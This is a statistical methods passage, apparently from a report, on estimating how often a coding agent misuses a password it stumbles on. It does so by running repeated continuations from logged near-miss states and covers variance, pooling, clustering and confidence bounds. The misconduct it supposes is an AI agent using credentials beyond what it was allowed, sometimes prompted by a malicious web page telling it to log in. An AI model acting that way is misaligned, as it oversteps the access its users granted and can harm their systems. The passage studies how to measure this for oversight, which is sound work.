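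Since $p_i(1-p_i)=p_i-p_i^2$, we have $v=\mu-\mu^2-\tau^2$. With one continuation per state, the brackets therefore add up to $1/\mu$, and the relative variance is $1/(K\mu)$. Counting real failures gives the same variance, because $K\mu$ is the number of failures the company would expect in its logs. A single continuation replaces the original ending with an equally informative one. The original ending could also serve as an extra run from each state, which would help a lot if $m$ were 1 but makes almost no difference with 50 continuations.

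Continuations also add no information if every state is either harmless or certain to fail, because every run from a state then ends the same way as the original session. Each $p_i$ is 0 or 1, so $v$ is zero and the relative variance is $1/(K\mu)$ for any $m$.

This can happen if the entry rule applies too late. For example, if it applied only once the coding agent had typed the login command and was about to run it, nearly every such state would end in failure, and the evaluator would in effect be counting failures. With the same number of continuations per state, an earlier rule on the same path never gives a higher variance than a later one, because its continuations average over more of what could have happened. But more sessions meet the earlier rule, so the evaluator has to run more continuations.

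### The invented data

If we treat the simulated shares as the true probabilities, the mean of $p_i^2$ is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.36)/40, or 0.02. Subtracting $\mu^2=0.0025$ leaves $\tau^2=0.0175$, and $v=0.05-0.02=0.03$. So

$$\text{RV}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{40}\left[1+7+0.24\right]=0.206$$

The relative standard error is 0.45, so the estimate is 2.0 ± 0.9 per 100,000. Differences between states account for 85% of the variance, the number of near misses for 12%, and the continuations for 3%. The incorrect relative standard error of 0.19 would have been correct if all 40 states had been equally dangerous.

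Counting the two real failures gives a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. To match the precision of the product estimate by counting alone, the company would need about 2.4 times as many sessions. This gain is useful, but far smaller than one might expect from 100 simulated failures. The next table shows the effect of changing the number of continuations.

| Continuations per state | Total | Relative standard error |
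|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.510 |
| 12 | 480 | 0.474 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.454 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 0.448 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.447 |

Increasing the continuations per state from 50 to 500 adds 18,000 runs and lowers the standard error by about 1%. Logging another 100,000 sessions, and running 50 continuations from each new near-miss state, would lower the standard error to 0.32.

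The evaluator has to continue the new near misses as well as count them. Suppose the company had a million sessions with 400 near misses but continued only 40 of those near misses, chosen at random. This is the fixed-number design that satisfies Bohrnstedt and Goldberger's condition, and the relative variance is 1/400 + 7.24/40, or about 0.18. The relative standard error would be 0.43, hardly better than before, because the evaluator would still know the danger of only 40 states.

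An evaluator can find the standard error without estimating τ² (which the next section covers) by using the squared scores directly:

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i f_i^2}=\frac{\sqrt{0.80}}{100{,}000}$$

This is 0.89 per 100,000, or 0.447 of the estimate. That fraction is slightly below the 0.454 from the longer calculation, which counted the noise from the continuations twice, because the spread of the shares already includes it. Dividing the squared sum of the scores by the sum of their squares gives 4/0.8 = 5, so the 100 simulated failures give about as much precision as five independent real ones.

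The standard error is also an estimate, and here it depends heavily on two states. If states like those occur twice per 100,000 sessions on average, about 14% of logs this size will contain none. With such a log, the company would estimate a rate of 0.8 per 100,000 with a standard error of 0.28. Both figures would be too low, and the company couldn't discover the missing kind of state from the log alone.

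The right standard error also depends on the question. If the company wants to know how many failures to expect on average in its next 100,000 sessions, all three terms count. If it only wants to know how much danger the 40 logged sessions were in, regardless of how they ended, the number of near misses and the choice of states are fixed, so only the continuation term remains and the estimate is 2.0 ± 0.15 expected failures. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same distinction for a benchmark with a fixed list of items, where using every item removes the uncertainty from choosing them.

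### The best number of continuations

The evaluator can spend money on more logged near misses or on more continuations from each. Let $c_s$ be the cost of one more logged near miss and $c_f$ the cost of one continuation. Using $K$ states then costs $K(c_s+mc_f)$. Multiplying this by the relative variance cancels $K$:

$$\left[1+\frac{\tau^2}{\mu^2}+\frac{v}{m\mu^2}\right](c_s+mc_f)$$

The best $m$ makes this product as small as possible. Expanding it leaves two parts that depend on $m$: $(1+\tau^2/\mu^2)\,c_f\,m$, which grows with $m$, and $vc_s/(\mu^2m)$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

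$$m=\sqrt{\frac{v\,c_s}{(\mu^2+\tau^2)\,c_f}}$$

Suppose a logged near miss costs as much as 100 continuations. In the invented data, $v/(\mu^2+\tau^2)=0.03/0.02=1.5$, so the best $m$ is √150, or about 12. The original design, which runs 50 continuations from each of 40 states, costs as much as 6,000 continuations. For the same money, the company could run 12 continuations from each of about 54 states, which would lower the relative standard error from 0.45 to 0.41. The choice of $m$ doesn't need to be exact, because running half or twice as many continuations per state on the same total budget raises the variance by only about 5%.

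The cost $c_s$ depends on where the sessions come from. The coding agent reaches one near-miss state per 2,500 sessions. If customers are already using the agent, the company pays only to store and scan 2,500 logs and restore one state for each near miss. If the company has to run the sessions itself to test an unreleased model, it pays for 2,500 full runs per near miss. If each run costs as much as a continuation, the best $m$ is about 61.

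At the other extreme, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) finds that one response per prompt is best when the total number of model responses is fixed and extra prompts use none of the budget. The formula here gives the same result, since the best $m$ falls to its minimum of 1 as $c_s$ approaches zero. But the evaluator then has no reason to simulate, because the original endings give the same precision.

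If the company can't collect more logs before it has to decide, the evaluator should run continuations until they add little to the uncertainty. With 15 continuations per state, the continuation term is 0.8, a tenth of the 8 that more simulation can't remove.

### Giving some states more runs than others

The evaluator can run different numbers of continuations from different states. A state that leads to failure about half the time needs more runs than one that almost never does, because its outcomes vary more. For a fixed total number of runs, the continuation term is smallest when the number of runs from state $i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies the same problem for language models that grade answers, where some answers get much more variable scores than others.

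In the invented data, splitting the 2,000 runs equally is simpler than the ideal split and nearly as good. The ideal split would cut the continuation term from 0.24 to 0.06, but the other terms add up to 8, so the relative standard error would fall only from 0.454 to 0.449. The ideal split would also give no runs to the 30 states with no simulated failures, which may be harmful.

The evaluator can save more continuations by skipping some of the less alarming states and using inverse-probability weights, as in the earlier example with 25 chosen states. With $f_i/\pi_i$ as the score of each chosen state, the sum of squares rises from 0.80 to about 0.84 on average. The standard error rises from 0.89 to 0.92 per 100,000, and the evaluator runs 1,250 continuations instead of 2,000.

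### Multilevel splitting

This variance formula is a special case within *multilevel splitting*, a family of methods for simulating rare events. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes the basic algorithm, which starts many simulated runs and keeps those that reach an intermediate threshold. The algorithm copies each survivor a fixed number of times, continues the copies with fresh randomness, and repeats this at each later threshold. The estimate is the number of runs that reach the final event, divided by the number of initial runs and by the number of copies made per survivor at each threshold.

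This method is splitting with one threshold, the entry rule, except that the first stage happened in the real world. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2016) derives the variance when the chance of success depends on where a run crosses each threshold. With one threshold and $m$ copies, that result reduces to the formula above.

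They also show how inefficient a poor threshold can be. In their example, half of all runs cross the threshold at points from which only 1 in 1,000 will succeed, while 1% cross at points from which 1 in 10 will. That 1% accounts for two-thirds of the final probability, and nearly half of all simulated runs are wasted. Here $\tau^2/\mu^2$ is about 22, three times its value in the invented data.

Lagnoux and Lezaud propose redrawing the threshold so that every point on it has the same chance of success, which makes the between-state term zero. For the coding agent, the entry rule would use estimated danger, such as "the chance of misuse has reached 5%", instead of the appearance of a password. But they assume that the simulated process changes continuously, so it can't jump over a threshold. An agent's chance of failure could jump from almost nothing to 60% when a password appears, and there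 would then be no state at 5% for a rule to select. The evaluator would also need to estimate the danger well at every step.

Splitting theory also covers where to place the thresholds. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, with the same number of trials at each stage, the variance is smallest when every stage has the same probability. In the invented data the two stages have probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.05, and equal ones would be about 0.0045 each. This result doesn't apply directly to an agent in ordinary use, because the company already has 100,000 trials of the first stage. Making the stages equal would require a looser rule that about 450 sessions meet, and running continuations from all of them.

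The evaluator could also add a splitting threshold within the continuations, for example by making copies whenever the agent writes the password into a command. Lagnoux and Lezaud find that, for equally dangerous states and a simple measure of computation, an extra threshold is worthwhile only if the chance of getting from one existing threshold to the next is below 1/9. The agent's average chance of 0.05 is below that limit, but an extra threshold would reduce only the continuation term, which is already just 3% of the variance. It would be more useful if failures were so rare that 50 continuations from each state produced almost none.

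### Repeated sampling in language-model evaluations

The same choice arises in ordinary tests of language models, where an evaluator can ask more questions or ask each question more times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. Write $x_i$ for the model's average score on question $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for how much its score varies between attempts. With $n$ questions and $m$ attempts at each, the variance of the overall score is

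$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(x)+\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{m}\right]$$

The questions correspond to near-miss states, with $\text{Var}(x)$ in place of τ² and $E[\sigma_i^2]$ in place of $v$. The 1 in the brackets has no counterpart because the evaluator decides how many questions to ask. Miller advises repeating questions until $E[\sigma_i^2]/m$ is much smaller than $\text{Var}(x)$. If the chance of a correct answer is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, two attempts at each question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

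He also warns against calculating a standard error as though all the answers were independent, which is the mistake behind the 0.19. A *clustered standard error* avoids this by adding up the deviations within each related group before squaring them. In Miller's example of a reading test called DROP, with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. In the invented data, clustering the 2,000 continuations by state multiplies the standard error of the average failure probability by 4.3.

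Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its choices are) just to make the results less noisy. This advice is especially good for continuations. Suppose that at temperature zero the agent always did whatever it had done most often before. Each state with a 0.10 chance of failure would become harmless, and each state with a 0.60 chance would become certain to fail. The estimate would by coincidence still be 2 per 100,000, but its relative standard error would go back up to 0.71. With other numbers the estimate would change too, and it would describe the agent at temperature zero instead of the one people use.

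Later studies have mostly supported adding new questions first. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so the recommended plan was to add questions before anything else. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses part of the budget for repeats and judges how large the error could be from how much they disagree. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, this method's confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations.

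Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the choice on systems that search the web before answering. They compared two search strategies using three designs, each of which used about 34 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes):

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
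| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise for the same number of tokens. When Ning and colleagues also counted money, that design still did better than the one with three searches at search prices up to $1 per 1,000 requests, but they couldn't tell whether it did better than the one with five answers. The cost ratio in the formula for $m$ should therefore include everything the company pays for.

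They also found that small pilot studies give unreliable variance estimates. On the same 48 questions, differences between questions made up 70% of the estimated variance with two searches per question but only 32% with five. An evaluator who estimates the best $m$ from 40 near-miss states has a similar problem. In the invented data, removing the two most dangerous states would change the best $m$ from 12 to 30. Since the exact number matters little, the evaluator can pick a round number in that range.

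### Sessions clustered by user or day

All the formulas so far assume that sessions are independent. But one customer may run the coding agent hundreds of times on the same project, and each session may find the same forgotten password. The log would then contain many near-miss states with a single cause.

A clustered standard error handles this too. Let $S_g$ be the sum of the session scores for user $g$, and $n_g$ the number of sessions that user ran. Then

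$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_g\left(S_g-n_g\hat\theta\right)^2}$$

If every user ran only a small share of the sessions, $n_g\hat\theta$ is tiny, and the evaluator can add up each user's scores, square the totals, and sum the squares. Suppose the two 0.60 states came from one user and the other states all came from different users. The sum of squares is 1.2² + 8 × 0.1² = 1.52, and the relative standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.62. If four of the 0.10 states also came from that user, the relative standard error would be 0.81. The relative standard error of direct counting would also rise, from 0.71 to 1.0, if the two real failures came from one user.

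Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations shows how much clustering can matter. The six affected runs give a rate of 4.3 per 100,000, with a standard error of 1.7 per 100,000 if the runs are treated as independent. But four of them belonged to one incident, so clustering by incident gives a sum of squares of 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. This raises the standard error to 3.0 per 100,000, about the same relative uncertainty as two independent runs would give.

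Sessions on the same day can also share a cause, such as a change to the system prompt or an outage that makes tests fail. Williams and colleagues treat each response as an independent trial in their error bars for misbehaviour rates. They generated only one response from each prefix, so the error bars include the variation between prefixes, but they leave out the week-to-week changes the team found.

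The evaluator should group sessions by whatever they are most likely to have in common, which may be a code repository rather than a user or a date. If both users and days could matter, the evaluator can calculate the standard error each way and report the larger as a precaution, although even that can be too small if both effects are strong. A reliable standard error also needs many groups, so grouping by day won't work with logs from only five days.

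Because near misses are clustered by user and project, another one from a user who already has ten adds little information. The company should therefore look for near misses from new users or projects, and $c_s$ in the formula for $m$ should be the cost of collecting one of these. That cost is usually higher than the average for a near miss, which justifies running somewhat more continuations from each state.

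## Pooling near-miss states that differ in danger

Differences between states accounted for 85% of the variance in the invented data. But the share of continuations that fail would vary somewhat between states by chance even if every state were equally dangerous, so the evaluator needs to work out how much of the variation reflects real differences in danger. The answer also affects how much *pooling* makes sense, which means using continuations from several near-miss states to estimate a shared failure probability or several related ones.

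### Separating real differences from noise

If all 40 states had a failure probability of 0.05, each would have a $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, chance of having no failures in 50 continuations, so we would expect about three such states. The invented data contain 30 states with no failures. They also contain two states with 30 failures each, which would be practically impossible at that failure probability.

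To measure the differences, the evaluator subtracts the expected simulation noise from the observed spread. With $m$ continuations from each state,

$$\text{Var}(f_i)=\tau^2+\frac{v}{m}$$

where τ² is the between-state variance and $v$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, as in the variance formula. The observed variance of the 40 shares is

$$s^2=\frac{\sum f_i^2-K\bar f^2}{K-1}=\frac{0.80-40\times 0.05^2}{39}\approx 0.0179$$

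The noise is the average of $f_i(1-f_i)/(m-1)$, which is 0.03/49, or about 0.0006. We divide by $m-1$ rather than $m$ because $f_i(1-f_i)$ is on average slightly smaller than $p_i(1-p_i)$. So τ² is about 0.0173, close to the 0.0175 we get by treating the shares as exact.

The subtraction matters more with fewer continuations per state. With five, the noise would be about 0.006, and an evaluator who ignored it would overestimate τ² by about a third. With one, an evaluator can't estimate τ², because two failures in 40 runs could mean that every state fails 5% of the time, or that two states always fail and the rest never do.

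If the states are nearly alike, the subtraction can give a negative number. Evaluators usually report this as zero, but a zero doesn't prove that the states are equally dangerous. A large estimate can be unreliable too. In the invented data, removing the two most dangerous states would reduce τ² to 0.0013, a thirteenth of its original value.

### What 2,000 continuations are worth

The *within-state correlation* measures how similar the outcomes of two continuations from the same state tend to be:

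$$\rho_w=\frac{\tau^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}=\frac{0.0173}{0.0475}\approx 0.365$$

The correlation between the outcomes of continuations from the same state is 0 if all states are equally dangerous, and 1 if every state either always or never leads to failure. In the invented data, a randomly chosen continuation fails 5% of the time, but if one continuation has failed, another from the same state fails about 40% of the time.

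The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the estimate of μ:

$$1+(m-1)\rho_w=1+49\times 0.365\approx 18.9$$

The 2,000 continuations therefore estimate μ about as precisely as 2,000/18.9, or 106, independent ones would. The standard error of μ is 0.021, but ignoring the correlation would give 0.005. Running more continuations from these 40 states could not make the estimate more precise than one from 110 independent continuations.

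### One precursor in 1985

In the invented data, 2 of the 40 states account for 60% of the estimated risk. Real data can be even more lopsided. Sattison lists the nuclear precursors of 1984 to 1986 by conditional core damage probability. The last row of the table below is a rough calculation that assigns each event the logarithmic midpoint of its band, such as 0.032 for the band from 0.01 to 0.1.

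| Conditional core damage probability | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 8 | 16 | 5 |
| Below 0.000001 | 15 | 23 | 15 |
| All precursors | 48 | 63 | 34 |
| Approximate sum of probabilities | 0.0085 | 0.038 | 0.0079 |

One event out of 63 accounts for about 84% of the sum for 1985. Its probability could be anywhere in its band, so its share could range from 62% to 94% if the other events stayed at their midpoints. In 1986, two events account for about 80% of the sum. The risk was more evenly spread in 1984, when the 16 events in the third band together contributed more than the worst event.

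The sum for 1985 is more than four times that of either neighbouring year, but without its largest event it would be the lowest of the three. The analysts used essentially the same models for all three years, so a change of method can't explain the jump. If an agent's estimated failure rate quadruples from one month to the next, an evaluator should first check whether a single state accounts for the increase.

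As with the 1987 precursors, the events below one in a million hardly affected the totals. Evaluators therefore don't need to distinguish a failure probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million in a nearly harmless state, and 50 continuations are too few to do so.

### How much to pool

The evaluator could pool the continuations from all 40 states and assign each state the same failure probability of 0.05. If every state has the same number of continuations, this gives the right total, but it hides the two states that most need attention.

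Estimating every state separately gives the same total. The two worst states keep their estimates of 0.60, but 30 states get estimates of exactly zero, which are less believable after only 50 runs each.

*Partial pooling* moves each state's estimate from its own share towards the overall average. This movement, called *shrinkage*, is larger when the state has few continuations or when the states seem similar.

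A common way to do this is the *beta-binomial model*. It describes the data in two steps:

1. Each near-miss state gets a failure probability $p_i$, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $a$ and $b$.
2. Each of the $m$ continuations from that state then fails with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, which gives $x_i$ failures.

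The mean of the beta distribution is $a/(a+b)$, and the within-state correlation is $1/(a+b+1)$. Setting these to 0.05 and 0.365 gives $a+b\approx 1.74$, so $a\approx 0.087$ and $b\approx 1.65$. Bayes' theorem then gives an updated estimate for each state:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{a+x_i}{a+b+m}$$

It is as though every state had started with 1.74 extra continuations, of which 0.087 had failed.

| Failures in 50 continuations | Number of states | Separate estimate | Partial pooling |
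|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Shrinkage lowers the estimates for the dangerous states and raises the others by the same total amount, so the new estimates still add up to 2.0 and the product estimate stays at 2 per 100,000. Shrinkage would be much stronger with only five continuations per state. A state with three failures in five would go from 0.60 to 0.46, and one with no failures would go from 0 to 0.013. The total would still not change as long as every state had five continuations and μ was the plain average of the shares.

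When states have unequal numbers of runs, partial pooling can slightly change the estimated overall failure rate. In the earlier example with 200 continuations from each of the two worst states, dividing all failures by all continuations gave 4.9 per 100,000. A beta-binomial model with the same within-state correlation weights each state by how much its runs add to the estimate of μ. It gives a state with 200 runs only about 3% more weight than a state with 50, and its estimate is 2.03 per 100,000. An evaluator who only wants the overall failure rate can skip the model and use the average session score. Partial pooling is more useful for ranking individual states, or for deciding which to investigate when each has few runs.

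### What the beta curve implies about new states

The model also makes predictions about near-miss states that nobody has logged yet. With these values of $a$ and $b$, about 71% of new states would have a failure probability below 0.01, and about 2.6% would have one above 0.5. These predictions assume that the failure probabilities of new states follow the same curve as those of the old ones.

Pooling affects the estimates for individual logged states. For a state with no failures in 50 continuations, the 3/N rule only limits the failure probability to about 6%, while the beta-binomial model gives a 95% probability that it is below about 1%. The extra confidence comes entirely from the other states, and it would be misplaced if this state were unlike them.

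The evaluator can check the curve by comparing its predictions with the data. The fitted model predicts 29 states with no failures, close to the actual 30. But it predicts about five states with one to four failures each, and the data contain none. In real data this would suggest that the agent meets a few distinct kinds of state, with little in between, and the evaluator should look in the logs for what separates them.

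### Letting the curve itself be uncertain

The calculation above treats $a$ and $b$ as known, although two states largely determine them. A *hierarchical model* adds a prior distribution for $a$ and $b$, called a *hyperprior*, so that uncertainty about the curve carries through to the results.

El-Gheriani (2017), in *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties*, works through an example with failure records for one type of device from 10 sources. The records range from no failures in 140 trials to 10 failures in 150. The calculation goes as follows:

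1. Each source has its own failure probability, and its failures follow a binomial distribution, as above.
2. The sources' failure probabilities come from a beta distribution with unknown $a$ and $b$.
3. Both $a$ and $b$ start with a very vague hyperprior.
4. A computer uses the data from all 10 sources to draw many plausible pairs of $a$ and $b$, using a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo.
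5. For each pair, the computer draws a failure probability for an imaginary new source. Together these draws show what to expect from a source not yet seen.

The draws averaged 0.0209, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.084. The interval reflects both differences between sources and uncertainty about the curve, so it would remain wide even with hundreds of sources. To find the uncertainty of μ, an evaluator has to calculate $a/(a+b)$ for each drawn pair and see how much it varies.

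El-Gheriani compares the 0.0209 with the plain average of the 10 shares, 0.0185, and concludes that averaging can be misleading. But nobody knows the device's true failure probability, so the comparison can't show which figure is closer to it. The difference is also small compared with the spread between sources.

The method matters more for an individual source. El-Gheriani adds an eleventh source with 7 failures in 125 trials (0.056) and updates its estimate to 0.026. This seems like too much shrinkage. If we estimate τ² for the original 10 sources by subtraction, it is about 0.0003, and the beta-binomial formula then gives about 0.044 for the new source.

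This is probably because El-Gheriani averages the draws of $a$ and $b$ and then puts the averages into the formula. A few very large draws can dominate those averages, and large values of $a$ and $b$ imply that the sources are nearly identical. It is safer to refit the model with the new source included, calculate that source's failure probability for each drawn pair, and then average the probabilities.

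Even with a hierarchical model, the evaluator would have only two very dangerous states of the coding agent to learn from. The estimate could therefore depend on the choice of hyperprior, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with a few different ones. The model also assumes that the states are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect one to be more dangerous than another. If some states come from payment systems and others from toy projects, that assumption is doubtful, and the evaluator can give each class its own beta distribution.

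### The Deepwater Horizon study

In April 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Cooke, Ross and Stern point out in *Precursor Analysis for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling* (2011) that large spills are rare in the historical record, which makes the risk of another hard to manage. Precursors, the events that can lead to a spill, are much more common.

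Yang, Khan and Lye (2013), in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, analysed the accident as a case study, using both a hierarchical model that combined precursor data from different sources and a conventional Bayesian method. In the conventional method, the analyst fixes the parameters of the prior in advance. The hierarchical model had hyperpriors on those parameters, so the data could influence them and the sources could differ.

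The change made the estimate more sensitive to the precursor data. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage, along with the ability to use indirect but relevant data. Greater sensitivity helps if the precursors reflect a real change in risk, but it is a drawback if they changed by chance, which can easily happen when one event accounts for most of the total. A single accident is also too little data to determine which method estimates the frequency more accurately.

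El-Gheriani objects to the data used in this line of work because the counts of blowouts in the Gulf included some caused by ship collisions and storms, which involve a different chain of events from a blowout that starts inside the well. A hierarchical model allows sources to have different failure probabilities, but it doesn't identify events that don't belong in the data. The coding agent has a similar problem if some logged states involve a stray password and others involve a malicious web page with instructions to log in. Pooling them would give the analyst little information about either danger, especially if the company is about to block such pages.

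*Probabilistic risk assessment of major accidents* (Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan, 2014) pooled accident precursors from many rigs in the Gulf. These included kicks (sudden flows of fluid into a well), leaks, and failures of blowout preventers (valves meant to seal a well in an emergency). The paper organised the precursors with an event tree, fitted a distribution for each failure probability, and showed how to update that distribution with data from a single rig. A company could similarly start with the distribution for all customers and update it with a large customer's near misses.

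In related work on blowouts, Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri used a multinomial distribution, which handles more than two possible outcomes, to represent the dependence between accidents and near accidents. The coding agent's behavior also has more than two possible outcomes, since it can ignore a password, report it or use it. A model with all three outcomes would show whether misuse fell because the agent reported the password more often or because it ignored it more often.

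### Forming classes without bias

The evaluator can sort the states into classes and estimate each class separately instead of pooling them all. The nuclear programme sorted reactors this way, at first with one set of event trees for each of the two main designs. In the mid-1980s it divided plants into seven classes according to how they would respond to upsets such as a loss of outside power. Sattison explains that a model too specific to one plant has too little operating data behind it, while one that is too generic gives limited insight. The La Crosse plant was so unusual that the 1987 analyses put it in its own class.

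These classes depended on how the plants were built, not on how many dangerous events they had produced. Sorting states by their simulated results would be misleading. Suppose again that all 40 states have a failure probability of 0.05, and the evaluator runs 50 continuations from each. The ten states with the highest shares of failed continuations will average about 0.09, and the ten with the lowest will average about 0.014. The evaluator would report a "dangerous" class and a "safe" class that differ more than sixfold, although all the states are equally dangerous.

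This kind of sorting also makes the results look too precise. In the invented data it produces three classes, with shares of 0, 0.10 and 0.60 and no variation within any class. If the evaluator treats the class sizes as fixed, the standard error of μ appears to be 0.004 instead of 0.021, because the calculation leaves out the main uncertainty, which is how many states of each kind the next log will contain.

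The simplest solution is to define the classes using only features recorded up to the near-miss state, such as the type of credential, whether a comment warns against using it, and whether the build needs data from the production database. The evaluator should fix the classes before looking at any continuation results. The company can then classify a new near miss immediately.

If the evaluator needs the results to form the classes, they can sort the states by the first 25 continuations from each and estimate the failure probabilities from the other 25. In the example with identical states, both classes would then average about 0.05. Using half the runs for estimation would raise the relative standard error of the product estimate in the invented data only from 0.45 to 0.46.

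But splitting the runs doesn't help with a search for features. Suppose an evaluator looks for what the two 0.60 states have in common and finds that both come from projects written in the same programming language. If a quarter of the states share that language, both of these would have it by chance about 6% of the time. If the evaluator tries 20 unrelated features that are each this common, the chance that at least one fits both states is about 70%. That feature would fit equally well in the second half of the runs, because they start from the same two states. The evaluator has to find the feature in one set of states and test it in another, which probably means waiting for more logs, since there are only two very dangerous states.

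### When classes improve the estimate

In an earlier example, a reviewer read the logs up to each near-miss state and marked 10 of the 40 as alarming. This is a legitimate way to form classes, because the reviewer hadn't seen any continuations:

| Class | States | Average share that failed | Contribution per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Other | 30 | 0.013 | 0.4 |

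The total is still 2.0 per 100,000, with the same standard error, because both come from the same 40 session scores. The classes explain about 23% of the between-state variance. Most of the rest is within the alarming class, which contains the two 0.60 states and four states that never led to failure.

The classes become useful when the company has many more near misses than it can continue. In the earlier example with 400 near misses, continuing 40 chosen at random gave a relative standard error of 0.43. Suppose the reviewer rates all 400 and marks 100 as alarming. The evaluator then continues 27 of these and 13 of the others, chosen at random within each class, and weights each class average by the size of the class. The relative standard error falls to about 0.28, assuming the rating works as well on the 400 as it did on the 40.

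### Thin and empty classes

Narrow classes often contain too few states to support a separate estimate. Suppose the company wants a figure for cloud tokens, but only two logged states involve one, and neither produced a failure in its 50 continuations. The class average is zero, but two states picked at random from the 40 would both show no failures 56% of the time, so this is almost no evidence that tokens are safer than passwords. Treating the 100 continuations as independent would put the class's failure probability below 3%, a far tighter bound than two states can justify.

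Partial pooling works for classes too. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance of the true averages between classes, $K_c$ the number of states in class $c$, and $s_w^2$ the variance of the shares within a class. The estimate for the class is

$$\hat\mu_c=w_c\bar f_c+(1-w_c)\mu,\qquad w_c=\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+s_w^2/K_c}$$

If $\omega^2$ is 0.004 and $s_w^2$ is 0.014, a class with two states gets a weight of 0.36, and the estimate for cloud tokens is 0.032 instead of zero. With 20 states and still no failures, the weight would be 0.85 and the estimate 0.007. Because $\omega^2$ measures differences between classes, a company with three or four classes can barely estimate it. The evaluator should try several values of $\omega^2$ and report how much the answer changes.

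Shrinking the estimates for classes can change the total, unlike shrinking those for individual states with equal numbers of runs. Adding 0.032 for each of the two token states would raise the total by 0.064 per 100,000 unless the other classes' contributions fell by the same amount. The evaluator should therefore keep the plain average over states for the overall rate on the logged mix of tasks, and use the shrunken estimates only for separate classes or a new mix.

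A class with no logged states has no share of its own, so the formula gives it the overall average. That average may be a reasonable guess if the new class is much like the old ones, such as passwords for another kind of database. It is not a reasonable guess if the agent is about to get access to a payment system, where its instructions and its reasons for using a credential could differ.

The evaluator can write test states for the missing class and run continuations from them, which replaces the borrowed average with evidence about the class itself. But the class would still add nothing to the product estimate, because its logged reach frequency is zero, as it was for the mobile apps in the earlier example.

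## Putting an upper confidence bound on the failure rate

In the estimate of 2.0 ± 0.9 failures per 100,000 sessions, the ± 0.9 shows how much the result typically varies by chance. A company deciding whether to release an agent usually wants to know how high the failure rate could plausibly be. For that it needs an *upper confidence bound*, a number computed from the data by a method meant to give a value at or above the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, here 95%. The share the method actually achieves is its *coverage*. A method designed for 95% can have a coverage of 85%, and the shortfall can't be detected from a single data set.

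The bounds below are one-sided 95% bounds for the invented data, in failures per 100,000 sessions unless stated otherwise. Most lie between 2.7 and 14. They differ mainly because the methods make different assumptions about the near-miss states, including those not yet logged.

### Multiplying two separate bounds

The simplest approach is to multiply the upper bounds of the two factors. The exact upper bound for a proportion is the value at which a result no higher than the observed one would have a stated small chance. With that chance set to 2.5%, 40 near misses in 100,000 sessions give a reach frequency of at most 54.5 per 100,000, and 100 failures in 2,000 continuations give a failure probability of at most 0.0605. The product is 3.3 failures per 100,000 sessions.

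Each of these is a 97.5% bound. Two 95% bounds would not be enough in general, because each may be too low in 5% of repetitions, and these need not be the same repetitions. As an extreme example, a method that ignores the data and randomly reports 0 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest gives a valid 95% bound for any probability. The product of two such independent bounds is 0 in 9.75% of cases, so its coverage is only about 90%.

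The solution is to split the 5% error allowance between the two factors by giving each a 97.5% upper bound. The product of the bounds can be too low only if at least one of them is too low, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates* (Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2014) uses this argument for the difference between two published estimates. The argument holds even if the two estimates are correlated, but it often gives a wider interval than necessary.

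They also show that two 95% intervals are enough if both estimates are approximately normal. The same reasoning works for a product, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum. The standard error of a sum never exceeds the sum of the two standard errors. Multiplying two 95% bounds would lower the result here from 3.3 to 3.1. But with few near misses the estimates are far from normal, so the evaluator should split the allowance.

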